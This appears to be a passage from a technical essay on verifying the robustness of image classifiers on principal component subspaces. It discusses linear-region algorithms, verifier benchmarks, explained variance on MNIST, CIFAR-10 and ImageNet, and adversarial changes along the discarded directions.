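When k = 1, the restricted set is a line segment. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm, ExactLine, that finds every linear region along such a segment. It marks the points on the segment where a neuron in the first layer changes sign. Between two neighboring marks the layer is affine, so its output is also a line segment. The algorithm then repeats this on each of these segments for the next layer.

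Their example is an imaginary network that assesses loan applicants from their age and their income in thousands of dollars. An applicant is 20 and earns 30, and expects to earn 50 at the age of 30, with steady growth in between. The network has two neurons:

- max(0, −1.7·age + income + 3)
- max(0, 2·age − 1.3·income + 3)

Over the ten years, the value entering the first ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero a third of the way along. The value entering the second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along. These crossings divide the segment into three pieces, and the network is affine on each.

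This is enough to decide a robustness query on the segment. The margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, is the minimum of several affine functions on each piece, so it is concave there. A concave function on an interval takes its lowest value at one of the ends. We therefore only have to evaluate the network at the marked points and the two ends of the segment. If the margin is positive at all of them, it is positive everywhere on the segment.

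With a fixed number of ReLU layers, the number of pieces is at most polynomial in the number of neurons, consistent with the region count for k = 1. In practice, most neurons keep the same sign along the whole segment, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. They applied it to ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. On one line of approach, they found a stretch where the network advised a strong left turn instead of the weak left turn it advised elsewhere on the line. This stretch did not appear in a plot made from sampled points.

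Sotoudeh and Thakur later built SyReNN, a tool that also handles two-dimensional regions. In a plane, each linear region is a convex polygon, and a neuron that changes sign inside the polygon cuts it in two along a straight line. For k = 2, this produces the same kind of polygons that Nolte and colleagues obtained from a TADS. The method extends to k = 3 and beyond, but polyhedra are harder to store and cut than polygons, and their number grows as in the table above.

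Lines are also useful when the original query has many dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest checking some lines for counterexamples before starting a slower complete verifier. Lines through x along the principal components would be reasonable to try, although the most damaging changes to an image may not lie along directions in which the data vary.

### Solving times on PCAMNIST

Bunel and colleagues created a benchmark called PCAMNIST to measure what makes a query slow. Its networks take the first k principal component coefficients of an MNIST digit and predict whether the digit is odd or even. Each query tests whether any input can make the score for "odd" exceed the score for "even" by more than a chosen amount. They vary this amount to control whether the property being verified is true and by how much, which they call the margin.

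The base case has 10 inputs, four layers of 25 hidden neurons and a margin of 1,000. The other problems change one parameter at a time:

- between 5 and 784 inputs
- between two and seven layers
- between 10 and 100 neurons per layer
- margins from −10,000 to 10,000

There are 27 problems in all, and each solver had two hours per problem on one processor core.

Problems with more inputs or wider layers took longer. Properties were easy when they were true or false by a large margin and much harder when the margin was small. Almost all the solvers showed similar trends, so Bunel and colleagues infer that some problems are hard in themselves and not just for a particular method. They draw no conclusion about network depth.

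Every network in that series has 100 hidden neurons, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable sign combinations, but fewer can occur when the input dimension k is small. The first layer can make at most 68,406 regions with 5 inputs, 7.1 million with 10, and 33.6 million with 25. More inputs can't raise this maximum, because the layer's 25 neurons have only 2²⁵ sign combinations. So the first layer's region count can't be the reason if a problem with 784 inputs takes longer than one with 25. A more likely reason is that each neuron's input can vary more when more coordinates change at once, which makes the bounds looser.

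PCAMNIST is weaker evidence about subspace restriction than its name suggests. Bunel and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of input dimensions k, so the weights change with k, and the network with five inputs is also less accurate than the rest. They advise care in generalising from 27 problems. A more direct test would be to verify one ordinary image classifier on U(x) for increasing k.

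In such a test, I would not expect solving time to rise steadily with k. The restricted sets for larger k contain those for smaller k, so the minimum score cannot rise as k grows. If it starts positive and ends negative, it is close to zero at some k, and the PCAMNIST results on margins suggest that the query would be especially slow there. Beyond that point, the verifier only has to find one counterexample, which may be quick even in a much larger space.

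### Splitting the input set or the neurons

The input dimension k also determines which kind of branch and bound works best. Halving the range of every input coordinate produces 2ᵏ boxes, which is 4 for k = 2, 1,024 for k = 10, and about 10³⁰ for k = 100. When a verifier splits on neurons instead, the number of subproblems doesn't depend directly on k.

Bunel and colleagues compared the two approaches on 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. Their best method, BaBSB, splits the input set. Before each split, it estimates how much splitting along each coordinate would improve the lower bound and picks the best coordinate. It solved 98% of the properties within an hour each, while Reluplex, an older solver that splits on neurons, solved 79% within two hours.

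The gain came from choosing the coordinate well, which reduced the number of subproblems by a factor of ten, and from recomputing tight bounds after every split, rather than from input splitting itself. A version that simply halved the longest side of the box differed little from one that split on neurons but computed its bounds in the same way.

On MNIST images, which have 784 inputs, BaBSB solved only some of the easiest queries. It has to test 784 possible splits before choosing one, and halving the range of one pixel barely changes the bounds. BaBSR was the most successful method overall. It splits on neurons and scores all the candidates in one backward pass through the network.

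Restricting an MNIST query to a small number k of components would make input splitting feasible again, since BaBSB would have only k cuts to test. But it would not shrink the linear programs that BaBSB solves after each split to recompute the bounds on all neurons. A neuron-splitting method that also recomputed all bounds this way solved none of the easy MNIST queries within 100 seconds. On a large network, it therefore makes sense to combine input splitting with faster bounds, such as those of CROWN.

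Input splitting can perform poorly even when a network has few inputs. In another benchmark, TwinStream, the networks have at most 25 inputs, yet the two input-splitting methods did worst. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network, subtracts one copy's output from the other's, and adds a positive constant. The difference is always zero, so the final output is always positive. A verifier that bounds the two copies separately does not account for this cancellation. The best results came from encoding each neuron's sign as a binary variable and passing the problem to a commercial optimisation solver.

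### What verifiers can do without reduction

Tools such as α,β-CROWN already verify ε-boxes around whole images, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread the bound computations over several devices. If these tools can prove robustness in all 784 or 3,072 input dimensions, a proof in six seems less useful and may no longer be necessary.

These problems are manageable in high dimensions because the box is small. Most neurons keep the same sign over a small box, and the verifier only has to split on the uncertain ones, whose sign can change. Ten uncertain neurons give at most 1,024 cases even in 784 dimensions, fewer than the 1,276 regions that 50 uncertain neurons can make in a plane. The value of ε, which sets the size of the box, therefore matters as much as the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues found that queries on the same network became harder as ε increased. They tested values between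 0.11 and 0.175 on MNIST networks trained with a method designed to make robustness provable.

More recent verifiers also avoid splitting parts of the box already proven safe. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) represents sets of inputs and outputs as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points c + Gβ, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and each entry of β ranges from −1 to 1. It is the image, or shadow, of a cube with one dimension per column of G. As the set passes through the network, c and G change and G gains columns for approximation errors, but the original entries of β still specify the input point, so a condition on the output can be translated into a condition on the input.

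In their example, the input set is a square with coordinates β₁ and β₂, and the first output is 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2. If this output is unsafe when it is at least 3/2, every unsafe input satisfies β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. These inputs form a triangle in one corner that covers an eighth of the square. The verifier can discard the rest and start again on the triangle, where its bounds will be tighter. Koller and colleagues combine this step with branch and bound on graphics processors, and claim results competitive with the leading tools of the 2024 competition.

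They also observe that most such methods scale poorly to large networks with high-dimensional inputs, because the approximation errors accumulate. Restricting the input to a subspace fits their representation well, because the inner box of coefficients, x + Pₖw with every |wⱼ| at most δ, is already a zonotope with k columns, whereas the ε-box around an MNIST image needs 784. A restricted query would therefore start with much smaller matrices, although every neuron whose sign is uncertain would still add a column.

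For ordinary ε-robustness, it is best to try the full box first and consider restricting the inputs to a principal component subspace only if the verifier times out.

Having few input dimensions matters more when the input set is wide. Suppose we ask whether a network gives the same class to all decoded images whose coefficients lie in a large range. Many neurons will change sign over such a set, so the small-box argument no longer applies and the number of regions becomes important. The same is true of networks like ACAS Xu, which have few inputs and specifications that cover broad ranges of flight conditions.

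Having fewer input dimensions matters most when we want more than a yes-or-no answer. An algorithm that lists every misclassified region, or draws a decision boundary exactly, must visit all the regions involved and cannot rule out most of them with a single bound. This is feasible on a line even for large networks, and in a plane or a few more dimensions for small ones.

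## How much variance the leading components keep

Restricting a query saves the most computation when k is small, but the first 10 principal components of MNIST keep only about half of its variance. Keeping 90% takes about 100 components. For CIFAR-10, keeping 99% takes more than 600.

### Counts for image datasets

*Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (Gupta, 2026) computed the principal components of 5,000 MNIST images, 500 of each digit. The 90% figure for MNIST comes from *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023). For CIFAR-10, *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) computed components from a random subset of the training images.

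ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, is harder to analyse because its images have many more pixels. In *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets*, Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) cropped 50,000 ImageNet images to the main object and shrank them to 40 × 40 pixels. The table also includes the galaxy images from *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) because that textbook gives counts at three levels for one dataset.

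| Dataset | Coordinates | Components | Variance kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 | about 50% | Gupta |
| MNIST | 784 | 50 | over 80% | Gupta |
| MNIST | 784 | about 100 | 90% | *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 620 | 99% | Pfrommer and colleagues |
| ImageNet objects | 4,800 | 1 | about 24% | Alsallakh and colleagues |
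| ImageNet objects | 4,800 | 5 | about 40% | Alsallakh and colleagues |
| Galaxies | 4,096 | 23 | 80% | *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* |
| Galaxies | 4,096 | 129 | 90% | *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* |
| Galaxies | 4,096 | 356 | 95% | *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* |

The table has no entry for k = 2 or k = 6, the values that Nolte and colleagues used for their decision graphs, but we can bound the variance they keep on MNIST. The eigenvalues are in decreasing order, so the first six components hold at least six tenths of the 50% that the first ten hold, or 30% of the total variance. Components 11 to 50 together hold at least 30%, an average of at least 0.75% each, so components 7 to 10 must each hold at least 0.75% too. That leaves at most 47% for the first six. By the same argument, the first two hold between 10% and 44%. A proof on a six-dimensional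 subspace of MNIST therefore covers only changes along directions that account for less than half of the variance.

SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with the same dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, is easier to compress. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest choosing k so that the components keep roughly 95% to 99% of the variance. In their main experiments, they used 450 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN. Even 150 is far too many for a verifier to list the linear regions.

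### The shape of the spectrum

The eigenvalues of an image dataset, sorted by size, fall steeply at first and then very slowly. In the galaxy images, the first 23 components hold an average of 3.5% of the variance each. The next 106 average 0.09% each, and the 227 after those average 0.02%. The remaining 3,740 together hold the last 5%. CIFAR-10 has a similar tail. Its first 620 components hold about 400 times as much variance per component as the other 2,452.

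The leading components keep a large share of the variance because pixels are correlated. Suppose n pixels each have variance s², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance is s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) along the direction in which all pixels change equally, and s²(1 − ρ) along every direction orthogonal to it. The total variance is ns², so the first direction's share is ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With thousands of pixels, this is almost exactly ρ, so if the correlation were 0.24, a single component for overall brightness would keep about 24% of the variance.

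In real photographs, neighbouring pixels are more strongly correlated than distant ones, so smooth patterns hold the most variance after overall brightness. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the first ImageNet component separates dark images from bright ones, and the second separates dark objects on bright backgrounds from bright objects on dark ones. The third contrasts top with bottom, the fourth orange with blue, and the fifth left with right. Later components mostly represent increasingly fine patterns, although the twelfth contrasts violet with green. It holds only 1.24% of the variance.

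Each fine pattern contributes little variance, but there are many of them, so the last few percent of the variance require many components. Halving the size of the smallest detail we want to represent roughly quadruples the number of patterns, because images have two dimensions. On MNIST, up to a fifth of the variance lies beyond the fiftieth component, although Gupta describes the curve as reaching a plateau after 50 to 60 components.

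### Centring, scaling and the choice of sample

A reported share of variance also depends on how the analyst prepared the data. If we forget to subtract the mean, the first component points largely towards the mean image, and its share can look much too high. For the earlier points (7, 6), (5, 8), (3, 2) and (1, 4), the first component kept 80%. Without centring, the matrix has diagonal entries 21 and 30 and off-diagonal entries 23. Its eigenvalues are about 48.9 and 2.1, so the first component appears to keep 96%. Most of that 96% comes from the mean's distance from the origin.

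Multiplying every pixel by the same constant, for instance to convert values from 0–255 to 0–1, scales all the eigenvalues by the same factor, so each component's share of the variance stays the same. Standardising can change the shares because it divides each pixel by its own standard deviation. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 99 and 1, the first component keeps 99% of the variance before standardising and 50% afterwards. Gupta left the MNIST pixels unstandardised because they already have a common scale and most of them are black. Standardising would give a border pixel that is grey in a handful of images the same weight as a pixel in the middle of the digit.

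For verification, another reason not to standardise the pixels is that the ε-box uses the same limit for every pixel in the original units. Standardising them changes the subspace, and its leading directions may then allow large changes in pixels that hardly vary in the data.

The sample must also be large enough. After centring, N images span at most N − 1 dimensions, so 99 components always keep 100% of the variance of 100 images, however complicated the images are. Alsallakh and colleagues say that the number of images should exceed the number of coordinates, and cite recommended ratios of images to coordinates from 1 to 100. Their own ratio is 10.4, and Gupta's is 6.4. At the common ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 coordinates, three times the number of images Alsallakh and colleagues had.

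Even with more images than coordinates, chance correlations make the leading eigenvalues too large and the last ones too small. If 784 pixels were independent with equal variance, all the true eigenvalues would be equal, but the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts that the eigenvalues computed from 5,000 images would range from about 0.36 to 1.95 times the true value. The effect on the first few components of MNIST is small because their eigenvalues are far above the rest. It matters more for the number of components needed to keep 99% of the variance, which depends on the small eigenvalues. A fairer test is to compute the components on one set of images and measure the share of the variance they keep on another.

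### Variance and class information

Principal component analysis does not use labels, so the directions with the most variance may not help to tell the classes apart. Suppose the first coordinate is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10 in both classes, and the second is 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. The first component keeps 99.97% of the variance but contains no information about the class, while the discarded second coordinate separates the classes perfectly.

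Gupta plotted MNIST images by their first two principal component coefficients and found that most images of 0 and 1 form separate groups, while 4, 7 and 9 are practically indistinguishable. Reconstructing images from only these two coefficients turned one image of a 5 into something that resembles both an 8 and a 3, and one image of a 7 into something close to a 9.

Nolte and colleagues measured how much this matters for classification. They trained small networks on the first k coefficients of MNIST images and tested them on new images:

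| Input | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 coefficients | 46% |
| 6 coefficients | about 74% |
| About a tenth of the original number of dimensions | about 90% |
| All 784 pixels | 91% |

Random guessing would achieve about 10% accuracy, so two coefficients are already informative. Six coefficients give 74%, although they keep less than half of the variance. Much of the remaining variance evidently comes from differences in handwriting that do not affect which digit was written.

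The near tie between 90% and 91% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each network had five layers of ten neurons and trained for only five epochs (passes through the training data), and 91% is a poor result for MNIST. The unreduced network's first layer computes ten weighted sums of the pixels, and everything after that depends only on those ten numbers. The experiment shows that ten weighted sums of about 78 components can be nearly as useful as the ten that brief training finds using all 784 pixels. A larger network could use more directions, so it might lose more accuracy when we remove some.

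Pfrommer and colleagues tested much larger networks, which they fine-tuned on projected images. They averaged each network's predictions over many noisy copies of each input. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.8% with 450 components and 87.8% without the projection, and it changed little as long as they kept at least 300 components. On SVHN, accuracy was 91.4% with 150 components and 92.6% without the projection. Fewer components can be enough for simpler classifiers. *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) describes 40 as a common choice for classifying MNIST digits by their nearest neighbours.

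These accuracies on ordinary test images show that a classifier can do without the discarded directions. They don't show how a classifier trained on full images responds when someone changes its input along those directions.

### Intrinsic dimension

The number of components also differs from the intrinsic dimension of a dataset, which is the number of coordinates we need to describe a small neighbourhood of the data when they lie on a curved surface. A circle in the plane has intrinsic dimension 1, since an angle specifies any point on it, but its variance is the same in every direction, so one component keeps only half of the variance.

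In images, the gap can be far larger. Consider a row of 100 pixels in which exactly one is white and the rest are black, with each position equally likely. A single number, the position of the white pixel, describes the image. However, the covariance matrix has 99 equal nonzero eigenvalues and one that is zero, so each of the 99 corresponding components keeps about 1% of the variance, and it takes 90 of them to keep 90%. Much the same happens when an object moves across an image, because the images follow a curve that keeps turning into new dimensions, and a flat subspace has to include all of them.

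Nonlinear estimators avoid this by using only nearby points. If data lie on a curve, doubling the radius around a point roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ, so counts or distances of neighbours give an estimate of d. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (Harley, Stinis and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison by Ansuini and others in the hidden layers of image classifiers. The number of components needed for 90% of the variance was roughly 10 to 100 times the nonlinear estimates. The factor may differ for raw images.

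Gupta suggests that the plateau in the MNIST curve points to a low intrinsic dimension. This may well be true of MNIST, but the row of pixels above has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and its curve has no plateau until the last component. Inferring from a low intrinsic dimension that a few principal components are enough is just as risky. If a nonlinear estimator returned 10 for some dataset, the first ten principal components could still miss most of its variance, and a proof on their subspace would not cover the curved surface whose dimension the estimator measured.

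### The size of the residual

Components that keep 99% of the variance may still discard differences between inputs that matter to a verification query. This depends on the distances in the query, which are small in robustness verification.

Let r be the explained variance ratio and s² the average variance of a coordinate, so the total variance over n pixels is ns². The mean squared length of the residual is (1 − r)ns². We can take its square root, s√(n(1 − r)), as a typical residual length. The longest change that the ε-box allows has length ε√n. Both lengths contain the factor √n, so their ratio, s√(1 − r)/ε, does not depend on the number of pixels.

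For CIFAR-10, assume s = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is close to the standard deviations commonly used to normalise its colour channels. The total variance is 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192. Keeping 99% of it leaves a mean squared residual of 1.92, so a typical residual has length 1.4. The largest change allowed by ε = 8/255, a common value for CIFAR-10, has length 1.7. Reconstructing an image from 620 components therefore typically changes it by about 80% as much as the largest change in the query.

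The typical change per coordinate is 0.025, which is below the limit of 0.031, but it varies across coordinates. If the change followed a normal distribution, about a fifth of the coordinates would exceed the limit, and the reconstruction would lie well outside the ε-box around the original. In real images, the residual is mostly fine detail, so the largest changes are probably at edges. To reduce the typical change to a tenth of ε, we would have to keep about 99.98% of the variance.

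For MNIST, Gupta reports an overall standard deviation of 78.85 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.31 on the 0–1 scale. This overstates the variance around the mean image because it includes the constant difference between the black border and the brighter centre. If we keep 90% of the variance, the typical residual therefore has length at most 2.7. The longest change allowed with ε = 0.1 has length 2.8.

A residual of this size is a problem mainly on the subspace through the mean, because the subspace through x keeps the residual unchanged. But a proof on the subspace through x still doesn't cover changes to the residual's fine detail, which varies between real images.

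### Rare classes and unusual inputs

Because the explained variance ratio is an average, it can be high even when the components reconstruct a few images very badly. Suppose the components keep 99% of the total variance, and one class makes up 1% of the dataset. If all the missing variance came from that class, the mean squared residual of its images would equal the total variance of the dataset. In the CIFAR-10 calculation, this is a residual length of about 14, compared with 1.4 for the dataset as a whole. The reconstructions would be about as far from the original images as a typical image is from the mean.

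That is the worst case for a class of this size. For individual images, Markov's inequality gives a similar limit, since at most a tenth of the images can have a squared residual more than ten times the average. No such limit applies to inputs outside the dataset. A fine checkerboard pattern, for example, is nearly orthogonal to all the smooth components, so its reconstruction would be close to a uniform grey image.

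We have to compute the residuals class by class to see whether the components represent all classes equally well. There is some reason to expect differences, because when Gupta analysed images of the digit 5 separately, the leading components represented features such as the slant of the top bar and the curve of the lower loop, which have no counterpart in a 0 or a 1. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts components separately for each class, but in the hidden layers of networks. The number needed to keep 99% of the variance there is much smaller than the number of units in the layer.

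### Hidden layers

Hidden layers can be far more compressible than inputs. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and projected the activations of the penultimate layer, the last before the class scores, onto their leading principal components. Keeping 95% of the variance took 14 to 16 components and changed each network's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Yadav gives the layer's width as 512 in all three networks, but this cannot be right for DenseNet121, because its activations had an effective dimension, (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ², of about 676 with added noise, and this measure cannot exceed the number of units.

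In ResNet18, one of the networks, keeping nine components preserved 90% of the variance and lowered accuracy by only 0.05 points. Keeping eight lowered it by 3 points, and keeping seven by 5. Neural collapse, in which the activations of each class gather around their class mean, would explain the sudden drop below nine components. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so after centring, the ten class means add up to zero and span at most nine dimensions. With fewer than nine components, some of the differences between class means disappear.

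Harley and colleagues needed even fewer components, with two or three enough to reach 90% of the full network's accuracy in the last three blocks of another ResNet-18. However, they trained new classifiers on the coefficients, whereas Yadav kept the original output layer, and 90% of the full accuracy is a more lenient target. In the earlier blocks, which are closer to the input, a linear classifier kept improving as they added low-variance components, up to the full dimension of the layer. Those components evidently still contained information about the class.

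Projecting one late layer also reduces accuracy much less than projecting them all. In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) inserted a projection after every layer except the output in 26 trained copies of VGG13, a convolutional network, and tested them on CIFAR-10. When the projections kept 99.9% of the variance in each layer, accuracy rose by 0.17 points, so some of the discarded directions contained only noise. At 99.6%, they could not detect a change in accuracy. At 99%, the networks lost an average of 1.8 points, compared with 0.03 points when Yadav projected a single layer of ResNet18 at the same level. Small losses probably accumulate from layer to layer.

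Late layers need few components because a trained classifier gradually removes variation in lighting, background and position that does not affect the class. The input still contains all of this variation, so we cannot assume that 15 components are enough for CIFAR-10 images just because they are enough in a penultimate layer. Moving the restricted query to that layer would not help much. Checking the class there is easy because only one affine layer remains, but the verifier would still have to analyse all the earlier layers to determine which activations the inputs in the ε-box can produce.

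## What a proof on the subspace leaves out

A robustness proof on U(x), the k-dimensional subspace through an input x, only covers changes to x along the first k principal components. It does not cover:

- changes along the discarded directions, which nearly every input in the ε-box involves
- other real inputs, since almost all of them have a different residual from x
- inputs from a distribution unlike the dataset, whose variation the components may describe badly

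A proof on M, the subspace through the mean, usually leaves out x as well, because it only covers inputs with no residual. How much this omission matters depends on how strongly the network responds to changes along the discarded directions. Some theory and a handful of experiments address this, and their results conflict in places.

### Zero volume

The restricted set has zero volume inside the ε-box when k is smaller than n. If its k-dimensional volume is V, thickening it by h on either side in each of the n − k discarded directions gives a set of volume V(2h)^(n−k), which shrinks to zero as h does.

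The restricted set looks even smaller if we count only images that a file can store. With 256 possible values per coordinate, the ε-box around a CIFAR-10 image for ε = 8/255 contains up to 17^3,072 such images, or about 10^3,780. Unless the components line up with this grid, x is the only one of them on U(x). We can round any other point of the restricted set to the nearest storable image, but this moves each coordinate by up to 1/510, partly along the discarded directions. The proof then applies to the rounded image only if the network is robust to these small changes.

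However, we cannot judge how much we lose from zero volume alone. If the network ignores the discarded directions, a proof on the restricted set also holds for every input with the same leading coefficients as some input in that set, even if their fine detail differs. Even a full ε-box with ε = 8/255 fills only about 10^−3,694 of the space of possible CIFAR-10 images, but a proof for it is useful because an attacker might choose an input from that box. If every real image lay exactly on M, a set of zero volume would contain all of them.

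The slope of the network along the discarded directions is more informative. Suppose the correct class wins by a margin of at least c on the restricted set, and each unit moved in any discarded direction lowers this margin by at most L. Then the margin stays positive at every input reached from the restricted set by moving less than c/L along those directions. The set of these inputs has positive volume. In the earlier three-input example, c = 1.4 and L = 10, so the restricted proof extends to values of x₃ below 0.14, about half the query's limit of 0.3.

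In principle, a small enough L could extend a restricted proof to the whole ε-box. We would have to verify the outer box of coefficients, which contains the coefficients of every input in the ε-box, and show that c/L exceeds ε√n. But bounding L is a verification problem in all n dimensions, so we would lose much of what the restriction saved.

### Networks trained on data in a subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that this slope can be large when the training data lie exactly in a subspace. They study networks of the form

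N(x) = u₁·max(0, w₁ᵀx) + … + uₘ·max(0, wₘᵀx),

where the sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Their assumptions are:

- All training inputs lie in a linear subspace P of dimension k.
- Each coordinate of each weight vector wᵢ starts as an independent normal random number with variance 1/n, a standard choice.
- Each output weight uᵢ is 1/√m or −1/√m at random and never changes, so training affects only the first layer.
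- Training uses gradient descent, full or stochastic, on the logistic loss.

If we first subtract the mean from all inputs, M becomes a linear subspace through the origin, so it can serve as P as long as the data have no residual.

Each training step changes wᵢ by a weighted sum of training inputs, which all lie in P. The part of wᵢ orthogonal to P therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training. This part has no effect on inputs in P, because its dot product with any of them is zero. The merged network in a restricted query also omits it, so the restricted proof would be the same however large it was.

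Outside P, the random parts do affect the output. Suppose a of the m neurons are active at a point x₀ in P. Each contributes its random part, multiplied by ±1/√m, to the gradient of N. The sum has n − k independent coordinates with variance a/(mn), so its squared length is about a(n − k)/(mn). Melamed and colleagues' first theorem makes this precise: with probability at least 1 − e^(−(n−k)/16), the part of the gradient orthogonal to P has length at least

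√(a(n − k)/(2mn)).

With 784 inputs, a 32-dimensional subspace and half of the neurons active, the bound is about 0.49. It increases as the subspace gets smaller, because more directions keep their random weights.

Whether a slope of 0.49 is dangerous depends on the size of the network's scores. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as the scores grow, so training practically stops once every training point has a moderately large score of the correct sign. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the smallest of these scores grows no faster than a power of log n. An input whose coordinates are of size 1 has length √n, so in high dimensions a change much shorter than the input should be enough to flip the class of the point with the smallest score.

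A steep slope at one point does not prove this, since the slope could level off a short distance away. The second theorem constructs an actual adversarial change. Add up the random parts of all weight vectors whose output weight is negative, and subtract those whose output weight is positive. Independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so moving along the resulting direction raises the input of every negative neuron and lowers the input of every positive one. Moving the opposite way has the reverse effect. The direction is the same for every input in P, and only the sign and the required length vary. If b active neurons have output weights that oppose the predicted class, the length is at most

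8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/b) · √(n/(n − k))

with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−(n−k)/16) + 1/√n).

This theorem also requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²n), which allows at most three hidden neurons for 784 inputs and k = 32. Melamed and colleagues call this requirement a technical limitation of their proof, and the theorem about gradients does not need it. The bound on the length of the adversarial change is also loose. With three neurons, one of them active and opposed to the predicted class, the bound is about 35 times the score, while an input with 784 coordinates of size 1 has length 28. The theorem shows that the adversarial change grows more slowly than √n, but it does not guarantee that the change is small for images the size of MNIST.

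Since the slope comes from the initial weights, one simple way to reduce it is to start with smaller weights. Dividing the standard initial weights by √(2n), which is about 40 for MNIST, keeps the orthogonal part of the gradient below 1/√n, or 0.036, with high probability. Another simple way is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)·Σ‖wᵢ‖² to the loss. With step size η, each training step then multiplies the random parts by 1 − ηλ, so they shrink exponentially. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking them by a factor of 40 would take about 74,000 steps.

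Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of smaller initial weights on a three-layer network, using MNIST images projected onto 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's initial weights by various factors, then attacked each trained network at 200 points. With smaller initial weights, both unrestricted attacks and attacks orthogonal to the subspace needed larger changes to the input. Attacks within the subspace needed changes of almost the same size as with larger initial weights. A query restricted to the subspace would therefore miss most of the improvement in robustness, as well as the original weakness.

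Unprojected images only approximately satisfy the main assumption. Melamed and colleagues found that capturing 95% of the variance takes 153 principal components on MNIST and 216 on CIFAR-10. Because the remaining 5% lies along other directions, training can change the weights there too. Those weights may shrink, or they may grow if the fine detail helps to tell the classes apart.

### Random subspaces and principal components

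*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that the smallest adversarial change within a random k-dimensional subspace is typically √(n/k) times as long as the smallest in the whole n-dimensional input space. For images of 784 pixels, a proof on a random six-dimensional subspace could therefore overstate the distance to the nearest misclassified input by a factor of about 11.

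For a classifier with two classes and an affine score, let v be the gradient of the score and s the score at x. The shortest change that brings the score to zero is along v and has length s/‖v‖. If the change must stay within a subspace, the shortest one is along the projection of v onto that subspace, and its length is s divided by the length of the projection. A random k-dimensional subspace captures on average k/n of the squared length of v, so restricting the change to it makes the shortest change longer by a factor of about √(n/k). For k of at least 250, the actual factor is within about 15% of this value with probability at least 90%.

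For other classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues assume that the decision boundary is nearly flat. They measure its curvature by fitting balls against it from either side. If k is a hundredth of n, the theorem requires every such ball to have a radius at least roughly 500 times the smallest adversarial change. The boundary of a ReLU network doesn't strictly satisfy this condition, because it consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, where no ball fits. Still, the formula worked well in experiments with four networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of the dimensions, the average factor was never more than 10% above √(n/k).

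We cannot apply this formula to principal components because its proof relies on the fact that projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is equivalent to projecting a random vector onto a fixed one. Principal components are not random with respect to the network, since we compute them from the same kind of data that shaped its weights. Training changes the weight vectors of a fully connected first layer by sums of training inputs, which mostly point along the leading components. The network's gradient may therefore lie much closer to the principal component subspace than to a random one.

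If a share q of an affine score's gradient, measured by squared length, falls in the kept directions, the smallest adversarial change within those directions is 1/√q times as long as the smallest adversarial change overall. The smallest within the discarded directions is 1/√(1 − q) times as long as the smallest overall.

| Share q in the kept directions | Smallest change in the kept directions | Smallest change in the discarded directions |
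|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | None exists |
| 94% | 1.03 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% (random, 6 of 784 dimensions) | 11.4 | 1.004 |

With a share of 94%, a restricted proof would miss very little, although an attacker could still change the class using only the discarded directions. To judge how misleading a restricted proof is, we therefore need to know both whether such attacks exist and how large the changes to the input have to be.

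Even a subspace with a clear structure can contain small adversarial changes. Fawzi and colleagues searched a subspace with 228 times fewer dimensions than the image, made from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". They found a combination of these words that was too faint to see but caused the network to classify the image as a pineapple.

### Attacks along the discarded directions

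Pfrommer and colleagues tested how large the changes have to be on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They attacked a Wide ResNet, a type of image classifier, assuming the attacker knows all its weights. The ordinary attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's loss and then clips the change to the allowed range. The restricted attack could use only the components beyond those that keep 99% of the variance on CIFAR-10, or 95% on SVHN.

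The restricted attack takes each gradient step in the coefficients of the change along the discarded components. Clipping pixels after a step would generally push the change out of the discarded directions, so the attack instead solves a quadratic program to find the closest change that stays in those directions and satisfies every limit. A solution always exists, because changing nothing satisfies every limit.

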